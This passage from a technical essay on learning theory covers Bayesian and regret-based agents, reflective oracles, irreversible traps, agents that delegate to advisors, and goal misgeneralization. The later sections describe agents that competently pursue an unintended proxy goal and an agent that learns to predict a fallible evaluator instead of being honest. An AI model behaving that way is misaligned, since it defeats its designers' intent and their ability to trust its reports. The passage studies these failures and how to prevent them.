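Grünwald and van Ommen expect trouble only when the posterior fails to concentrate on a few similar hypotheses, and they recommend ordinary updating to anyone who cares about logarithmic loss. Their evidence comes from simulations, and they leave open how often real data behave this way. In 2012 Grünwald proved that the method converges at good rates on a variety of problems, but the right $\eta$ depends on the unknown truth.

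A small $\eta$ would help with the fair coin, but this version of Safe Bayes does not systematically favor one. With $\eta = 0.01$ and 80 more heads than tails, the forecast would be 0.545 instead of 0.667, and the extra loss per flip would fall from 0.059 to 0.004. However, both hypotheses have the same average loss on a fair coin, so changing $\eta$ changes their weights but not their weighted average loss.

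### Two agents that model each other

Other agents in an embedded agent's world may be trying to predict it. Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem for Bayesian players requires each player's prior to contain a grain of truth about the other's policy. Some small classes of policies meet this condition. For example, suppose each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. Whatever prior a player has over that round, a best reply is another policy of this kind. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this condition because the best reply then falls outside the enlarged class.

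The players cannot fix this by adding the missing policy to their hypotheses because, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, doing so starts a loop. When one player adds the other's policy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change, and its best policy may change too. The other player must then add that new policy, which may change its own best policy. A solution requires a class of policies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about which policy in the class the other player is using.

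Ordinary programs cannot predict each other by simulation, because two programs that each run the other to see what it will do never finish. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's *Reflective Oracles* (2015) gives programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program could settle. Each question is whether a program $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and $T$ may query the oracle too. If $T$ always finishes, the oracle must answer "yes" when the probability is above $p$ and "no" when it is below. When the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

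A program can query an oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the random answer violates none of the oracle's rules. The proof that such an oracle exists uses a fixed-point theorem, as does the proof for MarketMaker's prices.

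With this oracle, a player can ask which of two actions has the higher expected reward. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein construct a class that contains every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policies for a wide range of priors over the class. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of answers that converges to the right one, but nobody can tell how close the current answer is.

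*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2016 paper did not fully prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's own setting, and supplies the proof. One of its examples is matching pennies, where one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Players who know the game and care almost entirely about the current round end up randomizing about evenly between heads and tails. A Bayesian never needs to randomize, but here both actions become equally good and the oracle breaks the tie at random.

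Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that this shouldn't happen if small random amounts disturb the payoffs. Exact ties then almost never occur, so rational players do not randomize, and they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class excludes such arbitrary disturbances. The oracle also has enough freedom in the probabilities it assigns to programs that never finish to make the two actions tie exactly. This answers the mathematical objection, but it is fragile as a model of real players, since real payoffs do contain small disturbances and nothing in a real player's prior adjusts to cancel them. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

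### Agents that predict themselves

A single agent can lack a grain of truth about itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI is uncomputable, so its list of computable environments includes neither itself nor another agent like it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines "joint AIXI", which uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict its own actions as well as its observations. In the simplest environment, each observation copies the action just taken. An adversary can pick a sequence of actions on which the mixture never becomes reliably confident of this rule. Joint AIXI might never choose such actions itself, so the result does not prove that it would fail in practice. Solomonoff's mixture includes programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. Rescaling them to add up to one lets the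 agent learn any deterministic environment. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's positive theorem about even-numbered bits also concerns the rescaled mixture.

Reflective oracles remove the difficulty because they let the agent include its own behavior among its hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues use one to construct an agent that is uncertain of its own policy, predicts its later actions and plans only one step ahead. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent. It also proposes a different oracle, which answers questions about the universal mixture itself. This oracle avoids assigning arbitrary probabilities to programs that never finish, but all agents must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

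An ideal agent of this kind does not need to reason explicitly about what others will do, because its predictions are already perfect. Such agents are again logically omniscient, which Demski and Garrabrant count among the main limitations of reflective oracles. Reflective oracles solve the problem of self-reference but not the problem of limited computing power.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows how much a Bayesian could gain from hypotheses about its own forecasts. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The oracle makes the predictor's own forecasts available to its hypotheses. One of them can therefore copy those forecasts on the odd bits and apply the rule on the even bits. The predictor and this hybrid have equal losses on the odd bits, so the regret bound limits the loss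 on the even bits alone. If $\xi$ is the predictor and $x_t$ is bit $t$,

$$\sum_{\text{even } t} \ln\frac{1}{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \;\le\; (K + C)\ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the hybrid's shortest description and $C$ is a constant. If $K + C$ is 100, the total loss on all even bits, forever, is at most 69 nats. Kusum also derives a form of calibration on every sequence. The hybrid does the work of a specialized trader or an incomplete model, so a Bayesian mixture could in principle share their main advantage.

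### How far the prior can grow

The usual Bayesian reply to all these examples is to enlarge the prior. Adding a hypothesis with prior weight $w$ increases the agent's predictive loss by at most $\ln(1/(1-w))$, which is small when $w$ is small. The main drawback is the extra computing time, as it is when Hedge gets more experts.

No computable prior can include every computable sequence either. For any Bayesian forecaster whose forecasts a program can calculate, we can define a sequence in which the next bit is 1 whenever the forecaster gives 1 a probability below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Another program can generate this sequence by running the forecaster. The forecaster loses at least $\ln 2$ on every bit, so its total loss grows without limit. But if its prior gave positive weight $w$ to the hypothesis that predicts this sequence with certainty, its total loss could not exceed $\ln(1/w)$.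 The sequence is therefore missing from the prior. Adding it produces a new forecaster, for which the same construction gives another missing sequence.

Most of nature does not react to forecasts this way, so a Bayesian may reasonably ignore the possibility when predicting rain, but competitors and predictors do react. In mathematical reasoning, the truth can be missing from the agent's hypotheses even without an opponent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. If an agent starts with a computable prior and conditions on each theorem it proves, none of its hypotheses is correct, and its beliefs can swing wildly.

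Kosoy's charge of a dogmatic belief in a simple world is too harsh when applied to prediction. Demski and Garrabrant reply that Solomonoff's mixture competes with every computable predictor even if the world is uncomputable, so only the predictors it is compared with need to be computable. The criticism is stronger for actions, because the known optimality results for AIXI and its Thompson-sampling variant all assume that the true world is among the hypotheses.

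When no hypothesis is true, a confident posterior is therefore not evidence of truth, and low logarithmic loss does not guarantee good performance at another task. Regret minimization has an advantage over Bayesian updating on the second point. In Grünwald and van Ommen's example, a learner that applied Hedge directly to squared error would be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the flat line, provided that the list of curves was finite and the outcomes were bounded.

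A regret minimizer's guarantee is only as good as its comparison class, and the same computing limits apply to that class. These limits also apply to traders and incomplete models, so a bounded agent can learn only the patterns described by the traders and models it can run.

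## Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent with the wrong hypotheses about a coin loses a little on every flip, but it can try again on the next one. An agent that falls into a trap cannot try again, and this can happen even when the true world is among its hypotheses.

### Two buttons

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 in each of the next $T$ rounds, and the other gives nothing. The agent cannot tell which is which, and if it presses neither within a minute, it also gets nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this kind of choice the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

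The panel works like the earlier example, in which one of two first actions caused a loss in every later round. The agent's expected regrets in the two worlds add up to $T$ whatever its probability of pressing A, so no learner can make its regret per round approach zero in both. The expected regret over 1,000 rounds is as follows.

| Choice | If A is good | If B is good | Average if A is good with probability 90% |
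|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toss a coin | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Press B | 1,000 | 0 | 900 |

A Bayesian with good evidence for A presses A, while an agent that minimizes its worst-case regret tosses a coin, as does an infra-Bayesian agent with both worlds in a single credal set. If the Bayesian has no evidence and considers the two worlds equally likely, it is indifferent and can expect to do no better than the coin.

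Some definitions of regret obscure the harm of irreversible mistakes because they compare the agent only with what it could still achieve after its own earlier choices, a fault that policy regret corrects. Plaut and colleagues note that under such a definition, an agent that has already pressed the wrong button counts as successful, because all its later actions are equally good.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a version with repeated choices. One action keeps the agent in a state where it receives a reward of 1 per round, and the other sends it permanently to a state with no reward. Many learning algorithms explore by sometimes acting at random, and Kosoy points out that such algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter. An agent that prefers the safe action but chooses between the two at random in 1% of rounds has less than a 1% chance of avoiding the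 trap for 1,000 rounds. A BRIA is in similar danger because it has to keep testing hypotheses that promise more than it expects.

Kosoy counts an action as safe if it does not lower the best reward the agent can still achieve in the long run. A permanent disaster that nobody could have prevented is therefore not a trap.

### The debate between Kosoy and Taylor

In 2018, Kosoy debated traps with the AI researcher Jessica Taylor in comments on the first version of Kosoy's research agenda. Kosoy had suggested that humanity has avoided traps mainly because its environment is forgiving. A single person or small group can rarely lead everyone into disaster, so human history roughly resembles trial and error, with each life as one attempt. Taylor replied that people avoid some traps by thinking. Nobody can test a theory of nuclear deterrence by starting a war, and no individual could have worked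 out alone, in one lifetime, how to deal with ozone-damaging gases.

Kosoy answered that a learner does not have to try everything. With Thompson sampling, for example, an agent never tries an action that its posterior already rules out. But Taylor asked what would happen if the agent gave a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is beneficial, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. Thompson sampling would act on this hypothesis with 5% probability in each learning period. If that probability never changed, a war would be more likely than not within 14 periods. A Bayesian that maximizes expected utility would start a war only if the benefit if the hypothesis is true were more than 19 times the harm if it is false.

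Kosoy suggested that the agent would first discard the hypothesis that favours war, because the agent's initial, peaceful policy loses the most value if that hypothesis is true. This might prevent the war, but the agent would be discarding the hypothesis because of that loss, not because of any evidence against it.

Taylor's own proposal was to drop the requirement that an agent be optimal in every environment. For decisions that affect a whole civilization, she preferred an agent more like AIXI, with a fixed prior that suits our world and no guarantee for other worlds. Kosoy objected that if such an agent succeeded in our world, it would be by coincidence. Taylor gave the Bayesian reply discussed earlier, that evolution selects good priors, but agreed that this does not explain why such a simple prior exists.

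Kosoy's other objection was that a Bayesian may be paralysed by unlikely fears, which she called "Bayesian paranoia". Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per day and suspects that raising its left arm would send it to hell, where it would earn nothing forever. If raising the arm is harmless, the agent will earn 0.51 per day from then on. With a long future ahead, it should keep its arm down whenever it gives hell a probability above

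$$\frac{0.01}{0.51} \approx 2\%.$$

An agent that avoids an arm out of fear never gathers evidence about it, so the fear never fades. If the fear is baseless, the agent's regret after 10,000 days is 100 and still growing. The dogmatic prior causes the same failure in AIXI.

Kosoy argued that some optimism has worked well in the past. Early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemistry knew too little to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if one of those experiments had destroyed the world, nobody would be alive to report it. Taylor has the better argument about nuclear war, where people already know enough to expect a disaster, while Kosoy's argument is stronger for dangers that an agent has no particular reason to suspect.

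### Assuming a forgiving world

The most common way to avoid the problem is to assume that every mistake is reversible. Many regret bounds require that the agent can reach any state from any other, or that it returns to its starting point after each episode. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives jumping off a cliff as an obvious counterexample. It adds that other agents make the problem worse, because they remember what has happened.

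Taylor objected that the second law of thermodynamics already makes the world irreversible. Kosoy replied that an irreversible change is a trap only if it lowers the agent's long-run value. She thought that with a lasting source of energy such as the sun, the world might be reversible in practice for agents that do not disturb it too much.

Kosoy also sketched an optimistic prior, which gives extra weight to worlds where the agent's policy would have low regret. Since the policy depends on the prior, the definition requires a fixed point, much like the prices in a logical inductor's market. Taylor called this prior a hack because it assumes that the world is favorable to the agent in some unexplained way. She compared it to predicting that things will end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity. She preferred to rely on specific features of our world that make many traps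 avoidable.

Optimism does not help with the panel, because the two worlds are mirror images. Kosoy noted that a learnable set of hypotheses must leave out at least one of them, and that treating them symmetrically means leaving out both. An agent whose prior leaves out both has no guidance on what to do if it meets a real panel.

A more cautious proposal in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts with some actions that the designer knows to be safe. The agent uses them to discover more safe actions, and so on. The guarantee compares the agent only with the best policy that uses safe actions the agent could discover this way. This also does not help with the panel, where pressing nothing is as bad as pressing the wrong button.

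### Asking someone who knows

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let an advisor choose an action for it. Kosoy's earlier *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with three actions. The first leads to a trap, the second gives a reward of 0 and the third gives a reward of 1. The advisor almost never takes the first action and divides its choices almost equally between the other two, so its average reward is about 1/2 per round. An agent that always delegated would do no better. But an agent that delegates for a while can learn from the advisor's choices which action is best, and then get an average reward of nearly 1.

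This version required the best action to be the advisor's most frequent choice. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) weakened the requirement for agents that can observe their own rewards. In the 2019 paper, the advisor must satisfy two conditions in every state:

- it never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward;
- it takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above some $\epsilon > 0$.

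The agent has $N$ hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the advisor would behave in it. It uses Thompson sampling, but before each action it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent usually delegates to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does. It drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$, because otherwise a very unlikely hypothesis could force it to keep delegating.

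The agent can't delegate forever, because each delegation yields, on average, information of order at least $\eta\epsilon$. Its initial uncertainty is only $\ln N$, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$.

Future rewards count less by a factor of $\gamma$ per round, so the agent effectively plans about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds ahead. Let regret be the shortfall from the optimal policy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, Kosoy proves that under every hypothesis,

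$$\mathrm{Reg}(\gamma) \;\le\; C\Big[N^6 \ln N\,\Big(\frac1\epsilon + |\mathcal A|\Big)(\bar t+1)\Big]^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ measures the cost of mistakes that the agent can recover from. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on regret falls by a factor of 10, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. The bound depends heavily on the number of hypotheses, though. Going from 10 to 1,000 raises it more than a thousandfold, whereas Hedge's bound would not even double.

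With the two buttons, a single delegation is enough, because an advisor that meets the conditions must press the good button. But the advisor has to know already which button that is. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* accepts that the advisor needs some such knowledge. It also considers an advisor that has beliefs about the environment but is uncertain about it. If those beliefs are calibrated under the agent's prior, the agent's behavior approaches what is best according to them, so delegation transfers the advisor's prior to the agent.

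Taylor doubted that an advisor would stay reliable once the agent had changed the world in ways the advisor did not understand, for example by starting to build a nuclear reactor. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of its reasoning, which the agent would have to continue. Since the advisor would never build a reactor without an explanation, neither would the agent. Taylor took this to mean that the agent's reasoning must be transparent. Kosoy agreed that the agent has to rely on human judgment when traps make testing impossible.

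Kosoy's bound covers only finitely many states, but a real agent may never see exactly the same situation twice. Plaut and colleagues prove a result for infinitely many states by assuming that the mentor's advice for one situation is also nearly right in similar ones. Their agent uses a version of Hedge to predict what the mentor would do. It follows the prediction if the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise, it asks for help.

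Even a low average risk can make catastrophe likely over many rounds. With a 0.1% risk in each of 1,000 rounds, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. Plaut and colleagues therefore show that their agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, shrinks to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. A single catastrophe can reduce the agent's total reward by up to $T$, so they use this result to prove that its total regret grows more slowly than $T$. This regret compares the agent with the mentor when both start from the same state and each faces the consequences of its own actions. Unlike Kosoy's agent, theirs is not guaranteed to do better than an imperfect mentor.

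If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, regret and requests for help both grow roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 3% of a million rounds for $n=1$ but 53% for $n=10$. The agent must also be able to measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### When is a mistake a trap?

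Regret, unlike expected reward, depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses, as in the example of money hidden in one of two boxes. Kosoy pointed out in the debate that whether something is a trap also depends on this division. Under a single hypothesis in which a fair coin inside the panel determines which button is good, pressing either button has zero regret, so there is no trap.

One could merge any prior into a single hypothesis. The policy that is best on average would then have zero regret by definition. A regret bound is therefore informative only if the hypotheses are kept separate, but if they contain traps, a good bound may then be impossible. Regret cannot be the basic standard for choices that involve traps, because someone must first decide which uncertainties to treat as the agent's ignorance and which to treat as randomness in the world.

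If low regret is possible, an ideal Bayesian achieves it anyway. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if some learner's regret vanishes under every hypothesis on a countable list as it plans further ahead, so does the regret of the Bayes-optimal agent with positive prior weight on each. For finitely many hypotheses the proof is short. The Bayes-optimal agent has the lowest possible Bayesian regret, $\mathrm{BR}$. Since regret is never negative, its regret under a hypothesis $\mu$ with weight $w_\mu$ satisfies

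$$\mathrm{Reg}_\mu \le \frac{\mathrm{BR}}{w_\mu}.$$

If another learner's regret vanishes under every hypothesis, $\mathrm{BR}$ must vanish too, and so must $\mathrm{Reg}_\mu$. A Bayesian that plans far enough ahead can therefore be paralysed only if no learner could do well under all of the Bayesian's hypotheses. The agent with the suspicious arm is an example, since no policy has low regret both when raising the arm is harmless and when it leads to hell.

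### Advice for a single choice

For a single high-stakes choice, the Bayesian approach is more useful, because a long-run regret bound gives no guarantee about one choice and minimizing worst-case regret can mean ignoring good evidence. A rough prior is often enough, since the agent at the panel only needs to know which button is more likely to be good. In Taylor's example, if the possible benefit and harm of nuclear war were equally large, any probability of benefit below one half would be a reason not to start one.

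This advice can be hard to compute. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, once traps are possible, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a small number of simple, deterministic hypotheses, so probably no efficient method always works. A bounded agent may have to settle for a cruder plan without knowing how much worse it is. The prior may also be wrong about which actions lead to traps, and the agent may never discover this.

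Kosoy thought regret bounds would still be useful for proving that an agent has learned what its advisor knows. A Bayesian also has a reason to ask for advice. If the agent at the panel gives A a 90% chance of being good, it expects to earn 900 over 1,000 rounds by pressing A, but it could earn 1,000 if someone told it the right button. So it should be willing to give up as much as 100 in reward for the answer, which is its expected regret from pressing A without asking.

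## What each approach predicts about misgeneralization

The agent at the panel has a clear goal but doesn't know how to achieve it. In goal misgeneralization, the agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use AI researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between "benign" and "malign" failures. A mouse that bumps into walls in an unfamiliar maze is merely incompetent, so its failure is benign, while one that runs past the cheese to an empty corner fails malignly because it competently pursues a goal nobody intended.

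*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals lead to the same behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere. This ambiguity creates a risk of misgeneralization, but an agent might still happen to learn the intended goal. It is also unclear how badly an agent must do before it counts as misgeneralizing. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the 2022 definition by Lauro Langosco and colleagues required low reward under the intended goal but did not formally define "low".

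### A proxy with odds of four to one

Suppose a mouse has trained only in mazes with the cheese in the top-left corner. Two hypotheses about its task fit every example: that it should find the cheese, which is correct, and that it should go to the top-left corner. Suppose also that the prior odds are 4:1 in favour of the corner hypothesis, which gives it a probability of 0.8. Solomonoff's weights would give these odds if the shortest description of the corner goal were two bits shorter than that of the cheese goal.

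Both hypotheses give the training data the same probability, so conditioning yields

$$\frac{P(\text{corner} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{data})} = 4 \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{corner})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{cheese})} = 4 \times 1 = 4.$$

The odds are the same after ten mazes as after ten million. We can therefore predict what a Bayesian agent will do in a new maze only if we know its prior. If the corner goal were 20 bits shorter, the odds would be about a million to one in its favor.

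One demonstration in a maze with the cheese outside the corner refutes the corner hypothesis if both hypotheses assign probability 1 to the moves they predict. If they instead allow a 10% chance of error in each demonstration, the odds in favor of the corner hypothesis fall to 4/9 after one demonstration and to 4/81, or about 0.05, after two.

Without such an example, a Bayesian mouse that can visit only one place, and gets a reward of 1 for choosing correctly, goes to the corner. But it still assigns a probability of 0.2 that the cheese is the correct choice, so, like the agent at the panel, it would give up some reward for advice, up to 0.2. A learner that keeps only its most probable hypothesis has no reason to ask for advice.

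A regret bound instead limits the mouse's total error, but not when the error comes. If the mouse forecasts the correct move in each maze by averaging the two hypotheses, its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the cheese hypothesis by at most $\ln(1/0.2)$, or 1.61. It incurs none of this excess while the hypotheses agree. When it first meets a maze with the cheese elsewhere, it gives the correct move a probability of only 0.2 and incurs the whole 1.61 at once. This could happen in the second maze or the millionth. The bound also doesn't limit the harm from acting on the forecast, since the loss is 1.61 whether the mouse misses a meal or runs into a trap. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the same point about continued training after deployment, which bounds average regret but still allows single errors.

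The bound also assumes that the mouse keeps learning. If the designer stops training and releases the mouse with fixed forecasts, it loses another 1.61 in every revealing maze, or 161 after a hundred of them.

Minimax expected regret alone does not resolve the ambiguity either. If either goal could be the right one, the mouse tosses a coin, as an agent following this rule does at the panel. The rule is much more useful when the designer can score the mouse in mazes with the cheese outside the corner. There, a mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1, while one that always goes to the cheese has zero regret in every maze. Minimax expected regret then selects going to the cheese whatever the prior odds, even if such mazes almost never come up in ordinary training.

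### Rare mazes and imperfect training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this last case. They call a maze "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a "low" reward on the intended goal, meaning a return more than $C$ below the best possible. In the remaining mazes, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Distinguishing mazes make up a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution and a larger share $\beta$ of the mazes the agent meets after deployment.

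Real training rarely finds an exact optimum, so they consider every policy within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Their first theorem concerns the standard reinforcement learning objective of maximizing expected return over a fixed distribution of mazes. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best training return, yet after deployment it pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return for the intended goal.

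To prove this, take a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and, in each distinguishing maze, falls more than $C$ short. It loses nothing in the other mazes and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average shortfall in training is at most

$$(1-\alpha)\times 0 + \alpha \times 1 = \alpha \le \varepsilon.$$

For example, if 1% of training mazes and 90% of deployment mazes are distinguishing, with $C = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 after deployment.

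The second theorem, on minimax expected regret, states that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best return after deployment, for every distribution over the same set of mazes. Because the agent sees the whole maze, a single policy could act optimally in every maze, so the lowest worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each maze, and therefore on average. In the example, the shortfall after deployment is at most 0.02. The bound does not depend on $\alpha$, so it holds however rare distinguishing mazes were in training.

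If the agent can't see everything relevant about the maze, the bound increases by the worst-case regret that no policy can avoid. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that a policy must be a minimax expected regret policy if it does well under every possible change in the distribution.

Subtracting the best achievable return matters here. If one maze has no path to the cheese, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so the maximin rule ranks them all equally, including the one that always runs to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirm that maximin training can misgeneralize when some mazes offer only low returns.

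The two theorems are not symmetrical, because the first proves only that a bad policy can pass the test. Whether training finds this policy instead of one of the many good policies that also pass depends on which policies the training method favours, much as the Bayesian prediction depends on the prior.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory by training neural networks to navigate computer-generated mazes. The last column gives the approximate share of training mazes that had to be distinguishing for standard training to produce the intended behavior.

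| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The standard method, domain randomization, draws every training maze from a fixed distribution. When distinguishing mazes made up a smaller share of training than these, the networks still did well in ordinary mazes but skilfully pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones. Training for much longer helped only slightly in Cheese on a Dish.

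The two alternative methods add an adversary that searches for mazes where the agent's regret is high, and they train the agent on those mazes more often. In prioritized level replay, the adversary can only reuse mazes already drawn from the training distribution. In ACCEL, it also makes small random edits to them. For the main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose edits that could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

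To estimate regret, the adversary must estimate the best return the agent could have got. A practical estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved in the maze. An "oracle" estimator solves the maze exactly, which is possible in these small worlds but not in most real tasks.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when 1% of mazes were distinguishing, while the standard method needed 10%. ACCEL with the oracle succeeded in all three worlds at every positive share of distinguishing mazes tested, down to one in 100,000. The other combinations failed below some threshold, since an adversary cannot reuse a distinguishing maze it has never found. When edits could create distinguishing mazes, ACCEL could succeed even if the original distribution contained none.

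The main failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimator did worse than standard training. Ordinary mazes there have 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key makes sense. Distinguishing mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a misgeneralizing agent wastes time on keys it can't use. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a maze but has never opened more than one, and opens 0.9 on average. The true regret is 2.1 chests, but the practical estimate is 0.1 because it compares the average with the agent's best result so far. The adversary therefore passes over the maze that the agent most needs to practise on. ACCEL's freedom to edit mazes seems to have made the problem worse by taking it further from the mazes the agent needed.

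The theory assumes that training can include distinguishing mazes and that the reward in them is correct, but the designer need not know the proxy goal or recognize these mazes. The assumption about reward is demanding, because designers are most likely to have overlooked errors in rare cases. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers an agent that learns from a fallible evaluator. Even if every evaluation in training is correct, the agent may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of being honest. If an adversary then searched for cases where these two policies give different answers, and the evaluator was wrong in those cases, training for low regret would reinforce the dishonest policy.

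### Average regret and worst-case regret

These results don't show that every regret minimizer is safe from misgeneralization. Suppose one training maze in 1,000 is distinguishing, and a mouse always runs to the corner. Its average regret is at most 0.001 per maze, so after a million mazes its cumulative regret is at most 1,000. A good bound on cumulative regret could easily allow this much. Minimax expected regret rules this mouse out because regret is measured on each maze separately, no matter how rarely that maze occurs.

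The standard objective also differs from Bayesian updating. If we treat the distribution over mazes as a prior, maximizing expected return is equivalent to minimizing Bayesian regret. But the designer fixes the reward function in advance, and the agent does not condition on evidence about which goal is right. A policy that maximized expected return exactly would also find the cheese in every distinguishing maze that has positive probability. The agent fails because these mazes are rare and training is imperfect. Li and Teng's predictor failed for the same reason.

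A Bayesian designer could therefore accept both theorems. One who expects 90% of later mazes to be distinguishing has a good reason not to train on a distribution where only 1% are. The regret-based methods still maximize average return, but over mazes the adversary chooses, which correspond to the least favourable prior. Their practical advantage is that the designer doesn't have to guess which mazes will matter.

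### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

If revealing situations are unavailable in training, an agent can wait until it meets one and ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, constructed a Bayesian learner that does this while imitating a human demonstrator. It has a prior over possible demonstrator policies and conditions on the actions the demonstrator takes. Before each action, it selects a "top set" of policies. A policy belongs to this set if its posterior probability is at least a fraction $\tau$ of the total probability of all policies that are at least as probable. The imitator then takes action $a$ with the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives it, and asks the demonstrator to act with whatever probability is left over:

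$$P(a) = \min_{h\,\in\,\text{top set}} h(a), \qquad P(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_a \min_{h\,\in\,\text{top set}} h(a).$$

For the mouse with odds of 4:1, both hypotheses are in the top set if $\tau$ is at most 0.2. In ordinary mazes they recommend the same move, so the mouse acts without asking. When the cheese is elsewhere, each hypothesis assigns zero probability to the other's move, so the mouse is certain to ask. The answer eliminates the corner hypothesis. With $\tau = 0.5$, the cheese hypothesis would not be in the top set, and the mouse would run to the corner without asking.

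Cohen and colleagues prove several guarantees for a setting that never restarts. If the true policy has prior weight $w$, it stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1 - \tau/w$. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \;\le\; \frac{|\mathcal A|}{\tau^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big).$$

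The imitator may keep asking the demonstrator for help forever, but less and less often. An event that is unlikely enough when the demonstrator is in charge provably remains unlikely when the imitator is, as long as the world reacts to an action the same way whoever chose it.

The proven limits are far too loose for practical use. For a mouse with two actions, $w = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.002$, the limit on the sum is about 33 billion, although one question is enough. Over 1,000 steps, the limit on the probability of a bad event drops below 1 only if the demonstrator has a probability below about $10^{-139{,}000}$ of causing that event. The algorithm did much better than these limits guarantee in a simulation by Cohen and colleagues, where it imitated an employee who chose restaurants for a travel agency's fussy clients. With about half a million possible policies, it asked for help in an average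 of about 487 of 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

All the guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy is among the hypotheses. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post presenting the result, Cohen points out that the imitator avoids one usual obstacle because it can be bigger than the person it models. But according to the paper, a computer model will always differ somewhat from a real demonstrator. The paper leaves approximate realizability to future work and has no general method for estimating $w$, which designers must do to choose $\tau$.

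### How many questions?

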